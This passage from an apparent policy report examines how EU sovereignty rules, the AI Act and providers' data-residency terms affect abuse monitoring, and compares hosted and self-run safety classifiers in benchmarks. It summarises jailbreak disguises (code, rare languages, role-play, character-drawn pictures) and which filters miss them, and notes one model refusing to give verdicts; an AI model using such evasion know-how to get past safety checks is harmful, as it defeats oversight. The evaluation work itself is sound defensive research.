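Abuse monitoring is another problem for the American company. For audits at level 2 and above, the annexes suggest checking for contract clauses that let the provider process data only to deliver the service, not for improvements or "any other secondary purpose". An auditor could consider abuse monitoring a secondary purpose, since it mainly protects the provider. Even if the auditor accepted the monitoring, records generated by the service would have to stay in Europe, so the company could compare them with its American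 customers' records only by bringing the American records to Europe.

American providers' access to level 3 depends on whether the Commission recognises the United States as an associated country. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said that American companies would currently find level 3 very difficult to reach because of the CLOUD Act, and that only European companies could qualify for level 4. An associated country must have a suitable adequacy decision and open its market to European cloud providers. It must also have no power to make a provider cut off service or apply sanctions that European law does not accept. American sanctions law would therefore be an obstacle even if Congress repealed the CLOUD Act.

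The European-owned operator has an advantage because the American developer only supplies the software. At levels 2 and 3, the operator would have to give auditors a full list of software components, block remote features that could disrupt the service and plan for the loss of its supplier. Auditors would also have to examine the source code of foreign components that matter for security. The developer might refuse to allow this for a closed classifier, fearing that leaked details would help attackers evade it. At level 3, the developer's engineers could not provide technical support, so the operator would have to diagnose faults itself. It would still depend on the developer for an improved version if attackers found a new way around the classifier.

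At level 4 the operator would probably fail because the developer decides how the software evolves. It could arguably pass, however, because the criteria cover "software", which EU law defines as computer code, and a modern classifier consists mostly of trained parameters. The recital also excludes the underlying model from the definition of the service. If a court accepted this argument, deployers could use an American-trained classifier at level 4, provided that Europeans controlled the code that ran it.

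The self-run classifier needs no level, even if an American company trained the model and published its weights, because the hospital is not buying a cloud service. If the hospital rented servers to run it on, the company that owned the servers would need the right level. If it paid a company to run the classifier, it would be buying a cloud service, and from level 2 upwards that company would have to be audited. Providers pay for these audits themselves, which could deter small European companies that specialise in safety tools.

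The bill, SecNumCloud and the Cloud Sovereignty Framework all lack a separate category for safety tools. A classifier that comes as part of a hosted model must meet the same conditions as the rest of the service, while one bought separately must qualify on its own. A hospital at level 3 could therefore run its chatbot entirely in-house and still be unable to send messages to a better American classifier. It could not justify using the American tool on patient-safety grounds unless it could show that no adequate recognised alternative existed. But exempting safety tools would allow hospitals to send abroad the confidential messages that the rules are supposed to protect, because a classifier reads the same messages as the model.

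### What the AI Act requires of deployers

The AI Act's main duties for deployers apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or help set health insurance premiums. Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and assign competent people to oversee it. They must also keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

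If a deployer has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. It must also report serious incidents, such as a death or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. It must report these immediately to the provider first, and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities.

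These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before these dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, however, have had to track and report serious incidents since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

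Many chatbots are not high-risk. The Munich insurer's chatbot probably isn't if it only answers questions about claims. The hospital's chatbot could be if it assesses patients' symptoms, because it might then count as a medical device. Article 26 doesn't require deployers to monitor chatbots that aren't high-risk, though they may have good reasons to do so.

Article 26 also does not require a hosted tool, or even a classifier. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and use their own judgement about the risks. A hospital could comply by running its own classifier and having a nurse read the flagged messages. The Act sets no minimum accuracy for classifiers, so a deployer could replace a strong hosted tool with a weaker one and still comply, as long as it followed the instructions and did not ignore signs of danger.

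### Conflict or a narrower choice

For most deployers, the AI Act and the sovereignty rules are compatible. The Commission writes in its explanation of the new bill that the AI Act "does not cover aspects of sovereignty". A deployer can keep its logs in Europe for six months at any assurance level. If it moves its model and classifier onto its own machines, it will control more logs and so have to keep more, which could improve oversight if someone reads them.

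The two sets of rules could conflict when a provider's instructions require a particular safety tool. For example, an American provider's instructions for a high-risk system might require deployers to screen every message with the provider's own hosted moderation service. A hospital at level 3 couldn't follow those instructions if it isn't allowed to buy that service. It could still comply with the law by choosing another system or persuading the provider to approve another classifier, but it would have fewer suppliers to choose from.

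Serious incidents could also be hard to investigate. The hospital would have to report one to the provider immediately. It could do so without sending the logs, and American providers of high-risk systems need a representative in the EU who can receive the report. But the provider's engineers in California might need the logs to find the cause, and under the rules for level 2 and above, a cloud company could not send logs generated by the service to California. The engineers would have to investigate in Europe or reproduce the fault without the original records.

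The most serious tension concerns the provider's own monitoring. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, including data from deployers. The clauses against secondary use could discourage a cloud provider from sharing that data. An auditor could still reasonably decide that monitoring required by law is part of delivering the service, and the list of audit evidence is only indicative. The Parliament and the Council could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the bill to allow legally required safety monitoring inside the EU.

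A public body that uses AI to screen job applicants may have to start monitoring a new system in December 2027. If the bill becomes law in 2027, the first risk assessments will be due in 2028, and some public bodies will then have up to a year to change services. A body that builds its monitoring around an American classifier might have to replace it soon afterwards, choose new thresholds for blocking messages and retrain its staff. It could avoid this by starting with a tool that would pass level 3, even though the law does not yet require one.

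### Would the bill change much?

Warso and Irion argue that the bill is likely to preserve the status quo. By Open Future's count, about 70% of public-sector activities would remain at level 1 because they do not contribute to "the preservation of public order". The bill would not require the same assessment of foreign-access risk for those activities as for the rest. Warso and Irion also worry that the levels could become a maximum, and want public bodies outside the public-order category to be able to demand more than level 1. If their reading is correct, most public bodies could keep an American classifier as long as its data stayed in Europe.

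Warso and Irion also found a gap in the restrictions on AI training. The ban covers data generated by using a service, but not explicitly all customer data, and it does not expressly stop a provider from training its own AI inside the EU. A company might therefore be able to improve its classifier with the messages that public bodies send it. This could help the classifier recognise misuse in European languages, but patients may not want a company to train on their messages. They recommend requiring the public body's explicit permission.

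The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, makes the opposite complaint in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026), that the bill excludes trusted providers because of where they are headquartered and how they are organised. This is accurate for level 4 and, for American companies, currently for level 3, but not for level 1, where an American-owned provider can qualify through a European subsidiary. The Commission defends the exclusions by citing an exception in the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement that allows countries to restrict public purchases when necessary to protect public order.

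Whether the bill changes too little or too much depends largely on how many activities governments assign to levels 3 and 4, which they haven't yet decided. The Commission expects most public services not to need the highest levels. The ICLE, an American law and economics think tank, acknowledges that the requirements formally apply only to the public sector but argues that the bill encourages shifting more work towards the highest levels. Connect Europe (2026), which represents European telecoms companies, welcomes the bill but wants its sovereignty requirements to be proportionate.

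CCIA has also put the bill's cost at €115 billion, six times the Commission's figure, in a study announced by Peters (2026) in *EU Cloud Sovereignty Carries Hidden €115 Billion Price Tag*. Rudra (2026), in *Big Tech Funded a €115 Billion Warning Against Europe’s Digital Independence*, reported that Amazon, Google and Meta had funded the study through CCIA's European branch, and gave the Commission's estimate as €18 billion. Amazon and Google sell cloud services that European public bodies might have to stop using, so they have a direct interest in a high estimate. That is a reason to examine the study's assumptions closely, though it doesn't make the estimate wrong.

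The total covers a decade in which governments and companies move their systems to other clouds and rewrite software, according to Slashdot's *US Tech Giants Warn Europe* (2026). Such an estimate depends mainly on how many systems move and what each move costs. Nobody can yet observe how many systems will move, because governments have not assigned any levels. Including companies also raises the total, although the bill does not require private companies to leave their providers. Some may follow the public sector voluntarily, as the Commission expects, but counting all their spending as a cost of the law is questionable.

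The Commission's estimates are uncertain too. Its working document put the cost of moving systems at between €620 million and €4 billion over three years from 2030, Agence Europe reported. The Commission also expects savings from cheaper IT systems and faster procurement, which depend on European providers becoming competitive. The €115 billion is best read as the cost of a large migration that the bill might encourage, rather than a forecast of what the bill would require.

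Replacing a safety classifier would probably be a small part of either estimate. A classifier receives text from an application and returns a verdict, so it is much easier to replace than a database or an office suite. The hospital would have to connect the new tool, test it on realistic messages and perhaps buy hardware. If the new classifier missed more patients in danger, the harm could be much more serious than these expenses, but a migration budget would not include it.

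## What providers' documents say about monitoring in each region

A hospital or insurer that has to keep its data in a particular region can use only the safety tools that providers sell there. Providers' product documentation is the best public evidence of which tools those are, but providers revise it often, so the date of the version cited matters. The documentation doesn't include how many customers use the settings that reduce monitoring or whether misuse rises when they do, so it can show which checks a deployer loses in a region but not how much harm those checks would have prevented.

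### Residency in exchange for less monitoring

OpenAI links data residency to abuse monitoring more directly than the other large providers. As of 6 November 2026, OpenAI lets API customers store data in ten regions. To use any region except the United States, a customer must first get approval for reduced abuse monitoring or a similar control, and sign a contract amendment on retention. Outside Europe, the control must be either modified abuse monitoring (OpenAI's version of the Azure option with the same name) or zero data retention (ZDR). An insurer in Sydney therefore can't combine storage in Australia with OpenAI's standard 30 days of monitoring logs.

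Under either control, OpenAI leaves prompts and responses out of the logs it uses to look for misuse. With modified abuse monitoring, a customer can keep using features that save data on OpenAI's servers, whereas ZDR turns off the option to save responses in the main text interfaces. Even under ZDR, a customer who uploads files or runs batch jobs still leaves data on those servers.

Both controls remove "customer content", and OpenAI describes classifier results as metadata derived from that content. OpenAI may therefore still know that an account has sent fifty suspicious prompts. But its staff could not read the prompts to check whether the classifier was right or the prompts were related.

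In return, the customer is responsible for its users' conduct and must comply with any law that requires it to moderate or report content. If someone sent the Sydney insurer's chatbot hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt, the full series might exist only in the insurer's own logs. OpenAI's public documentation sets no standard for how well the insurer must check those logs, though the contract amendment might.

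In the European Economic Area and Switzerland, OpenAI also accepts Safety Retention, under which it may store messages that its classifiers flag and have people review them. OpenAI reserves the right to impose this setting on particular customers, with written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. It also accepts an arrangement that stores encrypted logs for automated review. When OpenAI first offered European residency in February 2025, every API project in the region came with ZDR, according to OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025). OpenAI has since made it possible to combine European storage with more monitoring.

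OpenAI does not explain why it ties residency to reduced monitoring. One plausible reason is that it keeps its monitoring records in the United States, so leaving messages out of them is the easiest way to keep a promise about regional storage. The terms of ChatGPT Business, a subscription for companies, fit this explanation. According to *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored*, updated in early August 2026, OpenAI keeps these customers' abuse-monitoring logs in the United States whatever region they choose. If they choose another region, it also stores a copy of every prompt and response in the United States for an unspecified "limited time".

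A European company that uses ChatGPT Business keeps OpenAI's monitoring but sends personal data to the United States, so it needs the Data Privacy Framework or another legal basis for the transfer. A deployer whose national law forbids exporting the data could not use the product. OpenAI has separate data residency policies for its Enterprise and Edu plans.

Microsoft sells OpenAI models without forcing this choice. According to its privacy documentation, last revised in October 2025, Microsoft keeps flagged samples in the customer's own geography, so the Munich insurer can leave abuse monitoring fully on. Turning the monitoring down is a separate decision, and as of June 2026 Microsoft warned that some advanced models may have stricter criteria for doing so. Under its terms as of 23 November 2026, Google also stores the prompts it logs for suspected abuse in the region the customer selected.

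These examples suggest that OpenAI's condition comes from how it built its service, since Microsoft and Google can store monitoring records locally. A deployer that needs both data residency and provider monitoring may be able to get them by buying the same model from another seller.

Anthropic offers no European region on its own API. As of 23 November 2026, Anthropic's *Data residency* lists two options for where the model runs (the United States or anywhere) and one for where data is stored (the United States). A deployer that wants Claude in a European region has to buy it from a cloud company, which can also change who does the monitoring. For Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, Anthropic names the cloud company as the data processor, the party that handles the data on the customer's behalf. Anthropic remains the processor when a customer buys Claude through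 Microsoft.

### Where the check itself runs

OpenAI lists its free moderation endpoint among the services eligible for data residency, so a residency requirement does not by itself rule it out. But because the endpoint stores nothing, a promise about storage is of little use, and the deployer also has to ask where OpenAI processes the text.

OpenAI offers regional processing in the United States, in Europe and, for a few models, in the United Arab Emirates. In Australia, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, it promises only to store content in the region, and may process it elsewhere and hold it there temporarily. The Munich insurer could apparently have its messages checked in Europe. An insurer in Seoul would have to accept that messages might leave South Korea for the check, though OpenAI would not keep them afterwards.

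Providers' promises about where data is processed also have limits. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, updated in October 2026, says that eligible customers on the Enterprise and Edu plans can have the model run only in their region, but that other steps, such as extracting text from an uploaded PDF, may happen elsewhere. This matters to a deployer that must keep a patient's medical letter in Europe, because the extraction step handles the letter's full text.

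A location rule can affect how well Amazon's main safety tool, Bedrock Guardrails, checks text. Guardrails is a filter that a deployer configures with its own banned topics and limits on harmful content. It can check traffic to most models on Bedrock automatically, but for others, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the deployer has to send the text to the filter in a separate call. AWS's *Supported Regions and models for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* notes that this call works with any model, so a deployer could also use it to check a model running on its own machines.

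According to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*, as of 8 November 2026 the Classic tier of Guardrails supports only English, French and Spanish. The Standard tier supports many more languages and is better at detecting prompt attacks, which are attempts to make a model break its rules. But it requires cross-region inference, which lets AWS send a check to a data centre in another region when demand is high.

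What this means for a deployer depends on where it is. AWS's *Supported Regions for cross-Region guardrail inference* lists the possible destinations:

- **Germany:** Checks may run in Frankfurt, Ireland, Paris, Stockholm, Milan or Spain. A German deployer can use the Standard tier if its data must stay in the EU, but not if it must stay in Germany.
- **United Kingdom:** Checks stay in London, so a British deployer gives up nothing.
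- **United Arab Emirates:** Checks may run in India, Singapore, Japan and other countries in Asia and the Pacific.

An Emirati deployer that is not allowed to export its data would have to use the Classic tier, which does not support Arabic, so a data localisation law would probably make the hosted check much worse. The deployer could instead run its own Arabic classifier or use another provider that processes text in the UAE.

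Mistral, a French AI company, hosts data in the EU by default, but its *Where do you store my data or my Organization's data?* warns that some features may transfer data temporarily outside the EU. As of August 2026, Mistral's *Regional inference* offers processing in the EU or the United States at 10% above the normal price. This paid option suggests that ordinary requests may run elsewhere, so a deployer with strict data location rules should confirm where its moderation calls are processed.

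Mistral's hosted safety tool is free. In March 2026, Mistral released a version that can process long conversations in many languages and detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safety rules (Mistral, 2026). A deployer can call the tool separately or attach it to a chat request. Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* describes a setting for the attached version that blocks the request if the check itself breaks down. A hospital might prefer a chatbot that stops working to one that runs unchecked, although a patient in distress would then get no answer.

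Regional processing usually costs little. OpenAI adds a 10% surcharge for its newer models under data residency, and Anthropic adds the same surcharge to keep processing in the United States. This is unlikely to push many deployers away from hosted tools. Approval requirements and unsupported regions are bigger obstacles, especially for small deployers without an account manager.

### Who keeps and reads the safety records

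Remote access from outside the EU counts as a transfer, so a deployer has to know where reviewers work as well as where the records are. Microsoft makes the clearest promise, which is to use reviewers in the European Economic Area, but it covers only services set up there. A customer in Switzerland or Australia can have its samples stored locally, but Microsoft's documentation does not say which country its staff would read them from. Google's abuse-monitoring documentation refers only to "authorized Google employees", without giving their location.

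Google monitors some models more closely, wherever the customer is. It designates certain models from other companies, including Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, as "Advanced AI" and stores logs of all their prompts and responses in the customer's chosen region for up to 30 days. Both Google and the model's developer may use automated tools to search the logs for misuse. A customer can avoid this logging only if the developer offers zero data retention (ZDR) for the model and approves the customer. Google warns in its ZDR guide, as of 30 October 2026, that some Advanced AI features may not allow ZDR.

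For a version of its Gemini 4 Argon model with looser cybersecurity limits, Google stores request logs inside the customer's own cloud environment and searches them automatically. If the customer has a negotiated master agreement, Google's staff have no right to read the logs. This design lets Google look for patterns across many requests without keeping the records in its own storage, though the customer still has to trust Google's software with them.

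On Bedrock, whether AWS keeps data depends on the model and on a setting the customer controls. AWS's *Data retention*, as of 23 November 2026, describes a zero-retention mode that stores no prompts or responses. For some models, including Claude Fable 5.2, AWS must keep traffic and allow its staff to review it. AWS blocks those models for customers who select zero retention without special approval, so these customers may have to give up the most capable models.

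Bedrock's retention setting applies to one region at a time. A company that selects zero retention in Frankfurt and later starts using Ireland must select it again there, or each model's default will apply. If the company allows requests to run in other regions, AWS keeps any retained text in the region that processed it. A central security team can impose zero retention on the whole organisation so that no region is left on the defaults.

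Mistral normally keeps API inputs and outputs for 30 days to monitor for abuse, according to a privacy policy clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' legal terms. ConductAtlas' *Automated Moderation and Abuse Monitoring as Controller* explains that Mistral does this monitoring as an independent controller, meaning that it uses the data for its own purposes and not only on the customer's instructions. Neither the 30-day storage nor the monitoring applies to customers with zero data retention (ZDR). As of 21 November 2026, Mistral's *Zero data retention* states that ZDR covers the company's moderation service and that Mistral decides on each application for ZDR individually.

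Mistral's role as an independent controller could cause problems in audits at level 2 and above of the European Commission's proposed cloud law, because Mistral's terms reserve the right to a secondary use of customers' data. A public hospital could solve the problem of foreign ownership by choosing a European provider like Mistral, but it might then have to ask for zero data retention (ZDR), which would end Mistral's monitoring.

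Anthropic's zero data retention (ZDR) removes less because it has exceptions for flagged messages and classifier results. Two deployers that both have ZDR may therefore have very different monitoring.

| Provider | Safety tool | Regions | What the provider retains | Who reviews | What residency or ZDR switches off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Abuse monitoring | Storage in ten regions; processing in the US, Europe and, for a few models, the UAE | Prompts and responses, up to 30 days by default | OpenAI | Residency outside the US usually removes content from the logs, as does ZDR; Europe has alternatives |
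| OpenAI API | Moderation endpoint | Eligible for residency | Nothing | The deployer acts on the results | Nothing |
| ChatGPT Business | Abuse monitoring | Choice of storage region, but safety logs stay in the US | A copy of every prompt and response, for a limited time | OpenAI | Residency switches off nothing |
| Anthropic API | Safety classifiers and abuse monitoring | Processing in the US or anywhere; storage in the US | Depends on the model; flagged content up to two years | Anthropic | ZDR stops routine storage, but not storage of flagged content and classifier results |
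| Microsoft Azure | Content filters and abuse monitoring | Samples stay in the customer's geography | Samples flagged for human review | AI models, then Microsoft staff (in the EEA for EEA services) | Residency switches off nothing; modified abuse monitoring ends storage and human review |
| Amazon Bedrock | Guardrails and abuse detection | Many AWS regions; the Standard tier may use several | Depends on the model: nothing, flagged traffic or all traffic | AWS software, plus AWS staff for some models | Residency can rule out the Standard tier; ZDR blocks models that require retention |
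| Google Cloud | Safety classifiers and prompt logging | Logs stay in the customer's chosen region | Suspicious prompts up to 90 days; all Advanced AI traffic up to 30 days | Google staff; developers' automated tools for Advanced AI | Residency switches off nothing; ZDR ends logging where available |
| Mistral | Moderation service and abuse monitoring | EU by default; US optional | Most API inputs and outputs, 30 days | Mistral | ZDR ends abuse monitoring |

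### Government and sovereign clouds

A government cloud can include hosted safety tools. AWS runs GovCloud, two separate regions for American public bodies and their contractors, and offers Guardrails in both. Checks that start in GovCloud can move between the two regions but not to the ordinary cloud. In April 2026 AWS added a feature that lets an organisation enforce one set of filters on all its accounts, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) includes GovCloud in the launch. But in a table from December 2025, AWS (2025) listed the filter for harmful images in only one of the two regions.

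AWS's documents are less clear about what a European deployer can get. AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026 and operates it entirely within the EU, according to heise online's *AWS Sovereign Cloud*. The sovereign cloud's documentation includes instructions for Guardrails. But as of November 2026, AWS's lists of where the two tiers are available and where checks can run include GovCloud and no sovereign-cloud region. AWS refers sovereign-cloud customers to a general table for differences in features, but the December 2025 draft of that table had no column for the sovereign cloud.

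Guardrails may be available there despite these omissions, because AWS may not have updated the lists. A German hospital should get written confirmation of this before it moves its chatbot, and ask which tier it would get. The Standard tier needs a route between regions, and AWS lists none for the sovereign cloud. If only the Classic tier worked, the hospital's filter would not support German.

The sovereign cloud's privacy features could complicate the choice. heise online reports that AWS promises its staff will never be able to see prompts or responses that go through Mantle, its newer system for running models. That would suit a hospital bound by medical confidentiality, but AWS does not support Guardrails, its filtering tool, on the Mantle endpoint. The hospital would have to send each message to Guardrails separately, if it is available, or use another classifier.

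Microsoft and Google give less detail. Microsoft's privacy documentation refers readers to a separate comparison of the models in Azure Government, its cloud for American public bodies, but doesn't specify whether abuse monitoring works the same way there. It also has no separate terms for a European sovereign cloud. Google's abuse-monitoring documentation doesn't mention sovereign clouds.

S3NS runs Google's technology in France, but SecNumCloud's rules would stop Google's employees from reading suspicious prompts the way they do elsewhere. S3NS would have to monitor the traffic itself or leave that to its customers. Its reviewers might know French public services better than Google's do, but they would not see similar attacks on Google's customers in other countries.

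A deployer whose cloud has no suitable hosted filter can run its own classifier. In August 2026, Mistral released Shieldstral, an open-weight model that checks text and images against rules the deployer writes in plain language. Channel Insider's *Mistral Unveils Shieldstral, a 3B AI Safety Model for Custom Content Moderation* (2026) gives its size as 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The hospital could use it in a sovereign cloud or its own server room without waiting for a cloud company to add a region.

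## How hosted and self-run classifiers compare in tests

A hospital can switch to a self-run classifier without losing accuracy, at least for English text. In the newest independent test that covers both kinds, the best self-run classifiers caught more harmful prompts than OpenAI's and Microsoft's moderation services and raised fewer false alarms. There is less evidence for other European languages, and some of it conflicts. For severe misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, the most important comparison is with AI companies' strongest classifiers, but outsiders cannot make it because the companies do not sell those classifiers separately.

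### How to read the scores

Suppose a hospital's chatbot receives 1,000 messages, of which 50 are harmful. A classifier flags 60 messages: 45 of the harmful ones and 15 harmless ones. Researchers would describe its performance with four numbers:

- **Recall**, or detection rate, is the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags. Here it is 45 out of 50, or 90%.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of harmless messages that it flags. Here it is 15 out of 950, or 1.6%.
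- **Precision** is the share of flagged messages that really are harmful. Here it is 45 out of 60, or 75%.
- **F1** combines precision (P) and recall (R) in the formula 2 × P × R / (P + R). Here it is 82%.

F1 depends on how common harmful messages are. If only 10 of the 1,000 messages were harmful, the same classifier would catch 9 of them and wrongly flag about 16 others. Its precision would drop to 36% and its F1 to 51%, although it works as well as before. Many test sets contain a far higher share of harmful messages than real traffic does, so a classifier with a high F1 in a test can still produce many false alarms for a nurse who reads the flagged messages.

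Most classifiers give a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a message counts as harmful. A lower threshold raises both recall and the number of false alarms. Two tools can therefore look very different in a test simply because their developers chose different thresholds.

### Everyday harms in English

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom sells a classifier, tested 33 tools from 17 developers in *BELLS-O*. They ran 24 of the tools on 1,400 short prompts, almost all in English, with 100 prompts for each of 11 kinds of harm and 300 harmless ones. They wrote some prompts, took others from public datasets and generated the rest with a language model. They ran almost every tool five times, and the results barely changed between runs.

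The table shows the percentage of prompts that nine of the tools flagged. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Tool | Where it can run | All harms | Hate | Self-harm | CBRN | Cyberattack | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | Deployer's machines | 94.9 | 85.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, a general model | Deployer's machines | 93.5 | 74.6 | 93.4 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 0.3 |
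| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | Deployer's machines | 92.7 | 85.6 | 79.8 | 99.0 | 96.0 | 0.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Deployer's machines | 89.0 | 71.2 | 86.5 | 97.4 | 98.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Deployer's machines | 70.4 | 42.2 | 64.2 | 77.4 | 86.0 | 2.0 |
| Lakera Guard | Hosted | 89.6 | 83.0 | 91.0 | 98.0 | 92.0 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.2, a general model | Hosted | 89.5 | 64.4 | 66.6 | 99.0 | 99.8 | 0.3 |
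| OpenAI's moderation service | Hosted | 74.1 | 76.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 2.3 |
| Azure AI Content Safety (one run) | Hosted, or customer's premises | 52.9 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 51.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 |

Qwen3Guard comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, but a deployer that runs it on its own machines does not have to send Alibaba any text. It caught 21 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than OpenAI's moderation service. Much of this gap comes from harms that OpenAI's service handles badly, as it caught only 38% of the prompts about scams and manipulation, 46% of those about invading privacy and 47% of those about cheating, plagiarism and spam. The gap was 9 points for hate and 4 for self-harm, which could be chance with only 100 prompts in each category. A hospital that mainly wants to find patients at risk of self-harm would probably notice little difference.

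Qwen3Guard caught 91% of the 300 harmful prompts that the researchers wrote themselves, and OpenAI's service caught 62%. Training on public datasets therefore can't explain the gap, though it may give open classifiers an unfair advantage on test prompts drawn from the same datasets.

The choice of self-run classifier matters more than the choice between hosted and self-run. ShieldGemma-2B, a small open model from Google, caught only 18% of the harmful prompts. The general model gpt-oss-20b gave no usable verdict on a fifth of all prompts, mostly because it refused to answer. Meta's Llama Guard 4 did slightly worse overall than OpenAI's free hosted service, and much worse at detecting self-harm.

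Thresholds also affect these results. Qwen3Guard labels messages safe, unsafe or controversial. The table uses strict mode, which counts controversial messages as harmful. In loose mode, which counts them as safe, the larger model's recall falls from 94.9% to 82.3%. Lakera Guard ran with its default policy, so a customer might be able to reduce its many false alarms by changing the settings.

Waibl and colleagues tested only clearly harmful and clearly harmless prompts, and they expect more false alarms on borderline ones. A classifier that flags none of 300 harmless prompts could still have a false-positive rate of up to 1.3%. At that rate, an insurer with 10,000 harmless messages a day would get 130 false alarms daily.

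Hosted services vary a lot too. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five of them in 2024 to test how well they recognise hate speech. On a set of long online comments, Amazon's service wrongly flagged 7.5% of the harmless ones, while Google's flagged 58.4%. All five often missed hate speech that avoids slurs and relies on stereotypes or irony. The study included no self-run classifiers, and the Microsoft product it tested was older than the one in the table above.

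Hartmann and colleagues also found that some hosted services could perform better with other thresholds. On a set of implicit hate speech, Google's Perspective API missed 75% of the hateful messages at the threshold they used, but its scores ranked a random hateful message above a random harmless one about 83% of the time. A deployer could therefore catch many more hateful messages by lowering the threshold, but would also get more false alarms. The researchers want providers to give customers better guidance on thresholds.

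Specialised classifiers looked much worse in 2025 results. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), an earlier study from the same project as BELLS-O, found that general models with a very simple prompt consistently beat five commercial classifiers, and that none of the five was good enough for high-stakes use. In the 2026 test, the best specialised classifiers matched the best general models on ordinary harmful prompts. That helps deployers that must run their own tools, because specialised classifiers are usually smaller and faster.

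### Severe misuse and disguised requests

Several self-run classifiers in the table caught 97% or more of the prompts about weapons and cyberattacks, but these prompts were short and blunt, such as a one-line question about how to make a biological weapon. A capable attacker would disguise the request, so these results don't show that self-run classifiers can reliably stop severe misuse.

Waibl and colleagues therefore ran a second test with about 19,000 jailbreaks. Some hid a harmful request in code, a rarely used language or a role-play scenario, and others placed it among harmless questions. The researchers also disguised some harmless requests in the same way, to see whether the tools react to the content or only to the disguise.

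| Tool | Where it can run | Harmful jailbreaks flagged | Disguised harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | Hosted | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Hosted | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Deployer's machines | 88.2% | 14.7% |
| PIGuard | Deployer's machines | 72.7% | 58.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Deployer's machines | 67.3% | 9% |

A deployer that can run gpt-oss-120b would lose only about two points of recall compared with the best hosted general model. One that can run only a small specialised detector would lose much more. PIGuard, one such detector, missed over a quarter of the attacks and flagged most of the disguised harmless requests. These results come from a single run, so small differences may not be reliable. Almost every tool, hosted or self-run, failed on requests drawn as pictures made of typed characters, and the median tool caught 12% of them.

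Small detectors did better on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read, such as an email. PIGuard caught 92.1% of injections and wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless texts. Lakera Guard caught 95.6% and wrongly flagged 14.4%. No general model caught more than 69.2%, though the researchers had asked these models to look for harmful content, not specifically for injections.

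These tests cover single messages, so they leave out attacks that develop over a long conversation, AI agents that carry out tasks, and misuse that shows up only across many requests. They also don't test whether a classifier can tell a vaccine researcher's legitimate question from a similar one with a dangerous purpose, which is probably a classifier's hardest task.

Waibl and colleagues left out Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which may be the strongest tools for this job. These classifiers learn from artificial examples that a language model generates from a written list of rules. They were excluded because providers usually deploy them around their own models and don't offer them as separate tools. A deployer can't run them locally or rent them to protect another company's model.

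A deployer that moves its model in-house therefore loses these classifiers. The loss might matter little to the Munich clinic, because its patients rarely ask about nerve agents and an open model may be less able to help with such requests. A university that gives thousands of chemistry students access to a powerful open model would have more reason to worry.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) contains a rare comparison of released models with an internal classifier, Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI uses on its own services. In the hardest test, each model received several content policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right under every policy. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, the larger released model 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%.

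The difference almost disappeared on two public test sets. All three models scored about 83% F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation data. On ToxicChat, a set of real questions to a chatbot, Safety Reasoner scored 81.3% and the released models just under 80%. Public tests may be too easy to show what a deployer gives up by using the released models. But OpenAI chose the policies and the data for the harder test, and Safety Reasoner may have had an advantage on policies OpenAI uses every day.

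OpenAI did not give the released models additional training data on biology or cybersecurity. They still did well on blunt requests in BELLS-O, probably because the general models they were built from already contain a lot of knowledge of both subjects. A deployer could write a detailed policy on dangerous biology, but would need an expert to write it and examples to test it on, and few hospitals or insurers have either.

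### European languages other than English

Most of the evidence so far comes from English, but a clinic in Munich needs a classifier that understands German. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) built a classifier for 17 languages, including German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Swedish, Polish, Czech and Russian, and compared it with three hosted services and several open models. The table shows F1 on two of their test sets: RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts, and OpenAI's moderation data, which they machine-translated.

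| Classifier | Where it runs | RTP-LX, English | RTP-LX, other languages | OpenAI data, English | OpenAI data, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard (Qwen version) | Deployer's machines | 91.3 | 83.2 | 74.4 | 69.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Deployer's machines | 48.5 | 44.9 | 78.7 | 74.0 |
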